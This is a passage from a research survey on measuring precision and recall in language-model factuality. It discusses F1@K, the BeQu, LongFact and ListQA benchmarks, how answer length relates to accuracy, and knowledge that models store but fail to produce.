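- F1@K = the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if S is 0

For up to K supported claims, the score equals 2S/(N + K), with K taking the place of the gold list's length. Beyond K, more supported claims can raise the score only by raising precision.

*FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57 when K is 7. Those figures fit a reply with 6 supported claims out of 14. If K were 14, the same reply would have an F1@K of 0.43.

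The choice of K can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a short reply makes 10 claims, 9 of them supported, and a long reply makes 40, 24 of them supported.

| K | Short reply, F1@K | Long reply, F1@K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 14 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

The short reply scores higher when K is below 14, and the long reply scores higher when K is above 14. An evaluator who sets K at 32 has therefore decided that 15 extra supported facts outweigh 15 extra unsupported ones. This is a value judgement, much like the choice of β, but harder to notice because K looks like a technical setting.

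For each kind of request, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of facts in the replies of all the models they tested. This avoids choosing an arbitrary number, but it makes a model's score depend on its competitors. If an evaluator adds several wordy models to the comparison, K rises and a concise model's recall falls, even though its replies haven't changed. Jafari and colleagues call such targets "inherently brittle", since the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. K has a clear basis only in special cases, such as the task in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, where the model receives a set of claims and has to include all of them, so K is the number of claims supplied.

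Recall@K also doesn't check which facts the reply covers, as ordinary recall does. The model that answered a question about Leon Wildes with a long series of facts about immigration law could have had full recall. Overlapping claims can also inflate the count. SAFE drew four claims from one sentence about Longwood House, and they would count as four facts towards K if the search supported them all. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check sometimes discards verifiable claims, which would lower the count.

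Evaluators still use F1@K, and recent results show that it can hide the same differences as ordinary F1. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested closed-book models with about 14 billion parameters. Two of the models had almost the same F1@32 score on LongWiki, a set of requests for long answers.

| Model | Precision | Recall@32 | F1@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
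| Qwen2.5-14B with ten example answers | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.511 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, trained further with FActScore as a reward | 0.647 | 0.472 | 0.510 |

More than half of the first model's claims lacked support, compared with about a third of the second's. But the first model averaged at least 21 supported claims per reply, while the second can be credited with only 15.

The same study includes a real case where the order of averaging changes which model scores higher. The researchers trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B to cover a checklist of verified facts accurately, and another to make only claims that a separate model rated as likely to be true. On LongFact, with K at 64, the mean of the F1 scores for individual replies was 0.695 for the checklist version and 0.685 for the truthfulness version. Calculating F1 from the published averages of precision and recall gives 0.699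 and 0.704, which puts the truthfulness version ahead.

The two models nearly tied on F1 but differed widely on other measures. On LongFact, a judge model assessing overall quality gave the checklist version a win rate of 95.0% and the truthfulness version 36.8%. On biographies, the truthfulness version had the higher FActScore, 69.6% to 48.8%. Their F1 scores therefore give very little indication of which one a user would prefer.

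### Precision, recall and F1 side by side

Amazon's fmeval, a program for testing language models, calculates word precision, word recall and F1. Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues (2024) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* to compare seven unnamed models on closed-book questions, with 100 each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and BoolQ, which has only yes/no questions.

Three models did best on every measure. Another three had high recall but scored much lower on everything else, so the researchers read some of their replies. For a BoolQ question about whether garlic and onion are in the same family, the prompt listed "True" and "False" as the valid answers. Two of these three models tended to repeat the prompt, which contains both words, and the third regularly answered "False True". All three therefore had perfect recall on such questions, whatever the right answer was.

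These replies get very different F1 scores. One of the models that repeated the prompt wrote about 30 words, only one of which matched the gold answer "True", so its F1 is about 0.06. "False True" has a precision of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, though exact match would score it 0. A model that gave that reply to every yes/no question would average an F1 of 0.67, while one that gave a single answer and was right 60% of the time would average 0.60. Listing both answers is therefore a good strategy under F1 when only two are possible.

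The case study is small, and its explanation rests on a few examples from BoolQ, where repeating the prompt guarantees full recall. It doesn't show how common the problem was on the other two datasets. But it shows why the separate figures are useful, because the gap between recall and the other scores led the researchers to read the replies. The first page of a sample fmeval report for one of these models would not have revealed the gap, because it gives an F1 of 0.09 on BoolQ and two forms of exact match, but neither precision nor recall.

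## Whether models say too much or too little, and how length matters

When researchers ask closed-book models for everything they know about a subject, the evidence usually supports most of what the models write, but the models leave out most of the recorded facts. People often complain of the opposite problem, that models say too much and mix the right answer with wrong ones. Llama 2 70B Chat did this on the MultiSpanQA questions, which ask for only a few names or dates each. Its recall there was three times its precision.

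### Asking for everything a model knows

Giordano and Razniewski built their test, BeQu, by drawing random Wikipedia titles until they had 10,000 suitable ones. They rejected short articles, subjects with fewer than ten statements in Wikidata (a database of facts linked to Wikipedia), and titles that a language model rated as ambiguous or uninformative. For each subject, another program extracted about 17 reference triples from the Wikipedia article and 94 from web search results.

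The main prompt asks for all the facts the model knows about a subject, written as triples such as (Robbie Ryan, birth date, 1970). It mentions that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one only 5 or 10. A model that does not know the subject should return an empty list.

A judge model, Gemma 4 26B, checks each of the model's triples against the ten most relevant stored passages, and each reference triple against the model's whole list. It labels each triple supported, contradicted or undecided, and only supported triples count as successes.

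In September and October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on the same 500 subjects, five times each. The table shows eight of the models. The last column, calculated from the published averages, is a rough count of unsupported triples.

| Model | Triples per subject | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 | Unsupported triples per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8 | 64.0 | 34.9 | 0.45 | 16 |
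| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 84.4 | 26.4 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.9 | 88.7 | 25.0 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.0 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 0.34 | 17 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.4 | 88.7 | 14.0 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7 | 77.4 | 12.4 | 0.21 | 2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4.2 | 92.8 | 8.9 | 0.16 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.6 | 27.6 | 5.6 | 0.09 | 11 |

No model exceeded 35% recall, while the highest precision was 92.8%. Across all 20 models, the judge found support for about 64% of the models' triples and 19% of the reference triples. GPT-5 Nano is clearly precision-heavy. Gemma 3 4B has both low precision and low recall.

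Gemini 3 Flash has the highest F1, although it wrote about five times as many unsupported triples per subject as GPT-5.4. Not all of those triples are false. Across all models, the passages contradicted 11.5% of triples and neither supported nor contradicted another 24.2%. The contradicted share ranged from 3.1% for GPT-5 Nano to 25.3% for Llama 4 Scout. Typical errors were wrong birth dates, nationalities and film directors.

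### What moved the balance

Giordano and Razniewski also changed the settings and prompts for some models. Each row below compares two versions of one test. The prompt tests ran without reasoning, so the rows cannot be compared with one another.

| Model and change | Triples per subject | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, low to high reasoning effort | 11.0 → 23.3 | 85.3 → 76.9 | 17.2 → 30.6 |
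| GPT-5.4, low to high reasoning effort | 21.5 → 22.9 | 83.5 → 85.1 | 24.4 → 26.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low to high reasoning effort | 10.5 → 14.6 | 92.2 → 88.6 | 23.5 → 24.5 |
| GPT-5.4, fewest to most facts requested | 11.4 → 26.0 | 77.7 → 71.5 | 20.7 → 27.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, fewest to most facts requested | 11.3 → 56.1 | 68.6 → 49.4 | 19.6 → 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4, open prompt to fixed schema | 25.0 → 7.7 | 70.9 → 83.9 | about 25 → 11.7 |
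| DeepSeek V3.2, open prompt to fixed schema | 38.5 → 15.0 | 56.7 → 75.0 | about 26 → 12.6 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference only for Claude Opus 4.6. It returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. If we treat its longer lists as the short ones plus about 12 extra triples, roughly 69% of the extras had support, a lower rate than for the first 11.

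Reasoning does not always improve precision in long answers either. Before training a model with rewards for both precision and the number of correct facts, Chen and colleagues compared existing models on six sets of requests for long answers. The share of unsupported claims was 10 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen-2.5-32B. They suspect this is because developers trained the reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code.

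Asking for more facts raised recall, but only up to a point. The smallest request set an expectation of 5 to 10 facts for a popular subject and one for an obscure subject. GPT-5.4 wrote 11 on average, above even the range for popular subjects. For DeepSeek V3.2, a medium-sized request produced 38 triples per subject and 28.0% recall, while the largest produced 56 triples and 27.2% recall, with lower precision. A two-step prompt, which first asked for relevant relations and then for the facts under each one, raised DeepSeek's average to 172 triples per subject. Precision fell to 39.2% and recall stayed at about 25%. A few runaway lists inflate that average (the longest had 9,247 triples), but the extra output clearly added few facts from the reference lists.

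Fixed schemas had the opposite effect. The prompt listed the relations the model could use, taken from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on the web. When the researchers kept the vocabulary but removed the list, GPT-5.4's recall returned to 22.2% and its precision to about 71%, so the restriction on relations explains most of the shift.

Recall also varied with the subject. GPT-5.4 covered 24.2% of the reference triples for the least popular subjects and 38.7% for the most popular, while its precision stayed between 74% and 80%. In a test of ten kinds of subject, it returned nothing for 32 of 100 people and for at most 16 subjects of any other kind. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes it withhold information about people.

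A comparison of nine OpenAI models on 200 subjects supports the idea that recall partly measures how readily a model answers. F1 rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, but dropped sharply for some models in between. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision of the nine, 87.7%, but its recall was 13.5%, about half that of GPT-5.1. It probably stated fewer of the facts it knew, since a new release is unlikely to have lost half of its predecessor's knowledge.

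### Facts about things that do not exist

The researchers also asked three models about 100 invented subjects, including the Valdora Strait, the U-Bahn Dresden and the iPhone 19 Pro. The right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 wrote 213 triples about 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 617 about 91.

Llama's result shows that low recall need not come from caution. In the main test, it averaged only 6.4 triples per subject and returned nothing for at least about a third of the real subjects, but for only 9% of the invented ones. The names may explain part of this difference. A model can infer from the name "International Airport of Andorra" that the subject is an airport in Andorra, while many real Wikipedia titles give no such clues.

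The BeQu precision score covers only real subjects, so it excludes these inventions. A user who sometimes asks about things that do not exist will therefore see more false statements than they would expect from the score.

### Whether omission is the main limit

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that models are limited mainly by the facts they fail to assert, not by the precision of what they do assert. But the size of the recall gap depends heavily on the reference list.

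If an evaluator scores precision and recall against the same list, both count the same correct items, so recall is higher than precision exactly when the model gives more items than the list contains. On MultiSpanQA, Llama 2 70B Chat gave about 308 items for every 100 gold items. In BeQu, even Gemini 3 Flash wrote fewer than half as many triples as the average reference list contains. BeQu checks precision against passages instead of the list, so the rule holds only roughly there, but the rule still explains much of the contrast between the two benchmarks. Models will tend to seem to say too much when a test asks for two names and too little when it expects 110 facts.

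The prompt also encourages short lists by suggesting 5 or 10 facts for less popular subjects, and 62% of the BeQu subjects have fewer than 20 statements in Wikidata. Asking for more facts raised recall, but recall stayed below 30% in every version of that test, so the suggested numbers explain only a small part of the gap.

BeQu gives all reference triples equal weight, though many are minor. The reference list also contains overlapping facts. GPT-5 Nano wrote about four supported triples per subject but covered about ten reference triples, or 8.9% of the list.

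Some entries may not belong on the reference list. When Giordano and Razniewski applied their precision check to the reference triples, only 64.1% passed. The pass rate was 91.2% for triples from Wikipedia and 56.2% for those from the web. They attribute the low web rate mostly to searches that missed the relevant passage and to triples that were noisy or off-topic.

We can test how much this matters by assuming the worst case, in which every rejected triple is noise that no model could reasonably produce. Dividing recall by 0.641 gives 54% for Gemini 3 Flash and 41% for GPT-5.4. Both are still below the models' precision, which is 64.0% and 84.4% respectively. Some of the rejected triples are surely true, so the real correction should be smaller.

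The recall judge was also strict. Its decisions matched human judgments on 75% of a sample of 100 recall decisions, compared with 84% for precision. In one case, a model described the Ramal de Braga as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but the judge gave no credit for the reference triple that it is a branch line. Such strictness lowers measured recall, but the lists omit much of what the wider web contains, so recall against everything on record would be lower still.

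Results are less one-sided when the list of reference facts is shorter. On LongFact, Jafari and colleagues used about seven facts per request, and half the models scored higher on recall than on precision.

BeQu is therefore good evidence that current models leave out most of what is written about a random subject, even when asked for everything. It is weaker evidence that omissions are more serious than false statements. Someone who wants a short introduction to a railway line does not need 110 triples, but could still be misled by one wrong date.

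### More words and more claims

BeQu shows no significant correlation across models between the number of triples per subject and F1 (0.06 in the main text, 0.20 in an appendix). Length can still affect precision. When DeepSeek V3.2 went from the smallest request to the largest, its precision fell by 19 points and its recall rose by 8, yet its F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.35.

BeQu also measures length in triples, while other studies count words. An answer can gain words without gaining any claims or candidates. For example, one version of the training in *SanSi* (2026) lengthened a model's short answers from 2.6 words to 5.5. The exact-match score dropped by 22.9 points, to 9.6%, and F1 dropped by 10.4 points, to 29.1%, but the share that a grader marked correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. Typical additions were harmless, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the gold answer was "Dr. Socrates".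 The grader marked at most 0.7% of answers as hedged, so the model was not using the extra words to offer several guesses.

Counting claims is a better way to measure how much an answer says than counting words, but some claims tell the reader more than others. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), two annotators rated the level of detail in answers about 100 subjects. Answers from a model trained for accuracy contained some details but were vaguer overall than those from the model without that training. A model can raise its precision by wording claims vaguely, without declining to answer or making fewer claims.

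A longer answer can score higher on precision while being just as wrong about what the user asked. Wanner and colleagues falsified the key information in a set of answers, then recalculated precision after each claim. The score started low and rose as the answers added correct minor claims.

### When models have to write more

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only the number of words they requested to isolate the effect of length in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any that Wikipedia did not support. On a sample of 786 claims, its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 89% of the time.

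| Requested length | Precision, biographies (%) | Precision, other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 94.5 | 98.1 |
| 200 words | 92.2 | between the two ends |
| 500 words | 90.5 | 96.9 |

Precision fell steadily but only slightly as biographies got longer. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, a 500-word biography had nearly five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one and eight to nine times as many unsupported ones. About 90% of the claims in the additional 400 words were supported. The checker may account for some of the decline, since longer biographies tend to include more obscure facts, which are harder to confirm even when true.

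Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline.

In a test with GPT-4o, an early mistake had little effect on the accuracy of the rest of the answer. The researchers changed a detail in the first sentence of each biography, such as a date of birth, and had the model continue from there. The change lowered the first sentence's precision from 97.1% to 83.0%. The second sentence's precision fell by only half a percentage point, and the text after the first sentence was, as a whole, slightly more accurate than before (91.2% against 90.8%). In unaltered answers, a claim was slightly more likely to be unsupported if the one before it was, with a correlation of about 0.1, but this link did not extend beyond the next claim.

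This is good evidence that errors don't generally build up, though the altered sentences were a mild test because little in a biography depends on the exact day someone was born. A model that confuses two people with the same name, however, could make many related mistakes.

In a test of GPT-4o, the length of the preceding text had little effect on precision. The model wrote a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on their early life that varied in length. Precision in the career section was 92.5% when the early-life section had 100 words and 92.3% when it had about 400. Results were similar when the first section covered the person's private life instead.

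**The model runs out of facts it can recall reliably.** The researchers had the model write either 400 words about one part of a person's life or 200 words about each of two parts. They then combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics equally. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model split its words between two topics. For early life and career, precision was 88.3% with two topics and 86.0% with one. The total length was the same, so the difference came from how much the model had to write about each topic.

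Zhao and colleagues conclude that this third explanation is the main one. It also fits BeQu, where DeepSeek V3.2 produced many more triples in response to larger requests but hardly any more coverage. But Zhao and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, and a later study of smaller models finds a stronger link between successive errors.

### Whether one error causes the next

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. He estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of an answer and the relative increase in that share by the end. The table gives his results for three Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of requests for long answers. The final column is calculated from the other two.

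| Model | Unsupported at the start (%) | Relative rise (%) | Unsupported at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0 | 13.9 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2 | 96.6 | 42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1 | 152.8 | 28 |

The largest model made fewer unsupported claims than the smallest at both the start and the end of the answer, but Chakrabarti describes larger models as less reliable because their rate of unsupported claims rose more in relative terms. Weak models start with high rates, which leaves little room for a relative rise. On biographies, Qwen3-0.6B started with 97% of its claims unsupported, so its rate could not have risen by more than about 3%. The absolute rise is better evidence, and it was still larger for the 32-billion-parameter model, at 17 points compared with 9.

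He also found that an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two probabilities grew from 1.08 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 for the 8-billion-parameter model. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of an unsupported claim was about 29% after a supported claim and 50% after an unsupported one.

This conflicts less with the earlier study than it first appears, because a difference of 21 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, compared with about 0.1 for GPT-4o. Part of the difference may also come from the subjects, since a model will make more errors in a row about an obscure person it knows little about. Chakrabarti found the same pattern in a second analysis limited to answers with both supported and unsupported claims, but those answers can still differ greatly in difficulty.

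He then tried to stop earlier errors from causing later ones. At each step, a stronger model also scored the possible next words. Where the two models differed sharply, the program lowered the probability of words with unusually large disagreements. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. The method left the average disagreement between the models unchanged, but it still used the stronger model's knowledge to choose words, so the fall does not prove that earlier errors had caused the later ones.

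Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, fixed the number of facts instead. They wrote five questions on each of 600 topics and tested 16 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, first asking the questions one at a time and then all five in one request. Almost every model was more accurate when it answered the questions separately. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth.

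Correct and incorrect answers came in runs here too. After four correct answers in a row, accuracy on the fifth was 57%, and after three wrong ones it was 24%. Half the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of correct answers may only indicate an easy topic. The drop in accuracy from the first answer to the fifth may also reflect the order of the questions, because a language model wrote them from Wikipedia articles and may have put the best-known facts first. The comparison between separate and combined questions avoids both problems because it uses the same facts for each.

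### Longer and more accurate at once

Precision does not have to decline. The training by Chen and colleagues raised both precision and the number of correct facts. Li and colleagues also describe an answer that their checklist training made longer and more detailed without any errors that they noticed, but this single example is weaker evidence.

Training can also teach a model which facts to leave out. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model that accepts a target for the share of its facts that should be correct. Its training examples were answers with just enough of the least certain details removed to meet the target. At a precision of about 90%, the trained model gave more facts than one that only received the target as an instruction. With the target set at 100%, only 23.6% of its answers consisted entirely of verified facts, but none of the comparison methods produced any such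 answers.

### Answers a model has stored but does not give

A model that fails to give a fact may still have learned it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article text just before it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

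GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this definition. Without reasoning, they failed to produce 25% to 33%. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not give directly. The definitions widen the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on just one of two tasks, but as not known if it fails even one of four questions. The article text may also help a model guess. Still, a gap this large makes it risky to treat low recall as a measure of missing knowledge.

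*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) looked for the point at which an answer goes wrong by giving models the first token of the gold answer and letting them write the rest. A token is the unit in which a model produces text, often a short word or part of a word. If the question is which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, the hint "P" might lead the model to "Paris".

The experiments covered 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on closed-book questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions. The main results exclude one-token answers because the hint would reveal the whole answer.

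| Model | Wrong without the hint (%) | Wrong answers that the hint corrected (%) | Right answers that the hint spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 94 | 21.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 46.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32 | 44.5 | 4.8 |

The hint corrected 40% to 50% of wrong answers in every model except the three weakest. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected about the same share. It also raised accuracy in all seven languages of a second test, though less in Arabic and Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

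The hint itself gives information, so someone who knows that the city begins with "P" could guess Paris without remembering anything about the Olympics. Sok and colleagues ran several controls to see how much of the result this explains.

A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so supplying a first token does not help by itself. For Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy. A more informative control paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two cities, and tested each question once with its own first token and once with its partner's. It used wrong first tokens that the model had given about the same probability as the right ones. The model was more confident in the rest of its answer after the right first token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

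That preference is reliable across the four models tested, but modest. It suggests that models often hold some information about an answer they did not give. It does not show that every correction came from a stored fact, and some were probably good guesses.

Repeated attempts support the same interpretation. Llama 3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times without a hint. It reached the right answer at least once on 77% of the questions where the hint had corrected its error, compared with 59% of all the questions it had got wrong. Some of these right answers could be lucky guesses, but luck alone would not obviously make the rate higher for the questions where the hint had helped.

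The model could rarely use this knowledge unaided. A search over 36 possible first characters produced at least one correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually ranked its own wrong start higher. Choosing the correct answer would probably require outside evidence, such as documents found by a search.

The same data show how a recall-heavy reply can arise. In 43% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, the first token of the correct answer was among the model's likely first tokens, but the model chose another. When Sok and colleagues completed an answer from each likely token, at least one answer was right for about 41% of the model's errors. If the model had listed all of these answers, a score that counts any reply containing the right answer as correct would have risen from 62% to about 78%. The user would have received more right answers, each alongside at least one wrong one.

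## How the balance shifts with the kind of question

On a question with one gold answer, precision and recall differ only when the model names several candidates or declines to answer. If it names one candidate, both are 1 when the name is right and 0 when it is wrong. A question with five answers gives the model many more ways to include wrong answers or omit right ones. Counting right and wrong answers is even harder when each answer needs a date and a place, or when published sources disagree.

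### Single facts

*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters on two sets of closed-book questions. The 12,200 questions from KAMEL have 1.2 gold answers on average, and the 19,137 in YAGO-QA, which the researchers built from a database of general facts, have 2.0. On KAMEL, precision and recall over names never differed by more than 0.7 points, although both were below 9% for every model. On YAGO-QA, nine of the models had higher recall than precision, and the widest gap was 6.5 points.

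These figures came from exact match, so a model would fail if it gave a company's full French name where the gold answer was "RATP Group". The researchers therefore tried a method that lets a model write only names from a fixed list:

1. For a question about who owns a Paris metro station, a program collects every owner of anything in the database and keeps one standard name for each.
2. While the model writes, the program blocks any token that would not continue one of those names.
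3. After each name, the model either stops or writes a separator and begins another.

| Model, on YAGO-QA | Precision, ordinary (%) | Recall, ordinary (%) | Precision, constrained (%) | Recall, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 50.0 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4 | 24.0 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1 | 18.0 | 29.6 | 23.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.5 | 17.6 |

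Six of the eleven models, including the last two in the table, went from higher recall than precision to the reverse. Their weights and the questions were the same, so this balance partly reflects how a model has to write its answers. For a question about who made the Delta rockets, the gold answer lists four companies. Under the constraint, the model named only McDonnell Douglas, for a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/4. Its ordinary reply also included United Launch Alliance, which is right, and Lockheed Martin, which is not in the gold answer.

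Not all of the increase in scores reflects knowledge that exact match had missed. A list of owners also shows the model what sort of thing to name, which makes guessing easier. Llama-3.1-70B had an F1 of 32.3% with ordinary writing and 46.0% with the short lists, but only 35.8% when El Hamdani and colleagues replaced the short lists with one list of 3.6 million names. Most of that model's gain therefore came from narrowing the candidates.

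The researchers average their scores by relation, meaning the type of fact a question asks for, such as a person's citizenship or a building's owner. YAGO-QA covers 50 relations, and weighting them equally keeps a few easy ones from inflating the total. But each F1 in their main results matches the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall, so they apparently averaged precision and recall across relations before computing F1. Opitz and Burst advise against this because it favours lopsided models.

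### What a drug treats and who should avoid it

A model can also behave differently when asked for different facts about the same subject. A drug's indications are the diseases it treats, and its contraindications are the conditions that make it dangerous to take. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked four open models 450 questions about indications and 406 about contraindications. Each question offered five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Where possible, the wrong diseases were closely related to the right one. The table gives the results for two of the models, with precision calculated over the questions they attempted.

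| Model | Questions about | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Indications | 56.0 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contraindications | 25.1 | 24.1 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | Indications | 58.7 | 28.7 | 12.7 | 67.2 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | Contraindications | 12.8 | 19.7 | 67.5 | 39.4 |

Both models declined far more often on contraindications and were still less accurate when they answered. Declining more often usually lowers recall and raises precision, but here both were lower because the models had learned less about contraindications. About three in five of Granite's answers about contraindications were wrong. It still gave fewer wrong answers about them than about indications, so a count of wrong answers would make it look safer on the more dangerous subject. The third model, OLMo-2-7B, hardly ever declined on contraindications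 and got 64.0% of them wrong.

The likely cause is that general text contains less information about who should avoid a drug than about what it treats. For 574 drugs, Rayeed and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles named 20.3% of the sampled indications and 9.8% of the contraindications. Abstracts of medical papers had a similar gap, but official US drug labels named about 23% of each. The researchers compared indications and contraindications for the same drug, so the longer articles about famous drugs cannot explain the difference. The evidence is still correlational, because the researchers did not have the models' training data.

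Declining to answer was probably sensible in some cases. The questions ask which patients "must not" be given a drug, but four annotators who read sentences naming a supposed contraindication judged only 10% to 11% of them to be outright prohibitions and more than 80% to be warnings or precautions. In one question, the gold answer for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin is adult-onset myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, and the wrong options include other forms of myasthenia. If a model has learned that the drug is risky in myasthenia in general, declining to choose is reasonable.

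The models are also small, and choosing from a list is easier than recalling a disease unaided. The study is therefore better evidence that how often a model answers can vary within a subject than it is of how current medical assistants behave. In BeQu, GPT-5.4, a larger model, showed a similar tendency to decline questions about people.

### Lists of names

QAMPARI and RoMQA, two tests from 2023, have questions with several answers and score how far a model's set of names overlaps with the gold set. ListQA, from October 2026, also tests whether a model can attach the right details to each name. Its questions come from 3,765 Wikipedia tables. About three-fifths are what Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran call simple questions, which ask for a plain list. The rest are complex questions, which ask for details about each entry.

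A program first looks for the one-to-one pairing between the items and the gold list with the most word overlap, and then the judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, marks the items. Because the pairing is one-to-one, a repeated name earns credit only once. The order of the items does not affect the main score.

In one worked example, the question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The reply includes three of the four films in the gold answer, omits *Kanarie*, and adds *Wonderlus*, which was nominated in 2017 but did not win. The table shows this reply alongside two others from Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran.

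| Question | Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silwerskerm Award winners, 2017–2022 | Three right, one wrong, one missing | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Academy Awards won by *All Quiet on the Western Front* | All four right, three wrong | 4/7 | 4/4 | 0.73 |
| Dua Lipa's nominations for a choreography award, 2017–2024 | Two right, two missing | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 |

The second reply is recall-heavy and the third is precision-heavy, but their F1 scores differ by only 0.06. Someone who read the second reply would believe that the film won Best Picture.

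Precision and recall are close when averaged over many questions. Human graders marked 3,313 items from three models, and half the questions were simple and half complex. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 34.6% and a recall of 37.2%. The figures were 38.5% and 38.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, and 15.5% and 19.1% for Qwen 3.5 122B. All three gaps are much smaller than the gap for Llama 2 70B Chat on MultiSpanQA.

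The instructions may explain much of this balance, because they give the model a range of 3 to 10 main items for every answer. The gold lists average 4.67 items, and the three models gave about 5.4, 5.0 and 7.0 per reply. Their lists were not much longer than the gold ones, which keeps precision and recall close together. The same question without a suggested length might get a much less balanced reply.

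Under these instructions, a model that can recall only one or two of the answers has to either add guesses to reach three items or stop early and fail on format, which is scored separately. An answer that listed two correct nominations for Dua Lipa got a format score of 0 because it was too short. The main score does not reward saying "I don't know" either, which Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge as a limitation.

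Models typically scored only 1 to 3 points higher on gold lists of three than on longer ones. Every model did better on facts that do not depend on a period than on questions restricted to certain years. Scores were lowest for Africa and Asia, but the regional comparison is less secure because 78% of the questions concern the United States and all are in English.

Order matters much more on the roughly 15% of questions that require it. For these, a stricter score compares each item with the one in the same position in the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 on these questions fell from 55.5% to 43.1% under this rule. Some of that fall may come from omissions, because leaving out the first item moves every later one into the wrong position. If a question asked for the first four winners of a prize, a model that correctly named the second, third and fourth, in order, would score 0.

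### Giving the model the source page

To find out whether models lacked the facts or just failed to organise them, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran repeated the test with the source Wikipedia page in the prompt. F1 rose by 34 to 65 points for all nine models.

| Model | Simple, closed-book (%) | Complex, closed-book (%) | Simple, with page (%) | Complex, with page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 | 86.0 | 82.8 |
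| Gemma 4 31B | 22.0 | 7.3 | 83.2 | 76.6 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 5.1 | 0.5 | 43.7 | 28.7 |

When Claude was given the page, the gap between simple and complex questions shrank from about 21 points to 3. It could evidently arrange names and details once it had them, so its trouble with complex questions in the closed-book test was mostly in recalling the facts. The smallest model still had a gap of 15 points when given the page.

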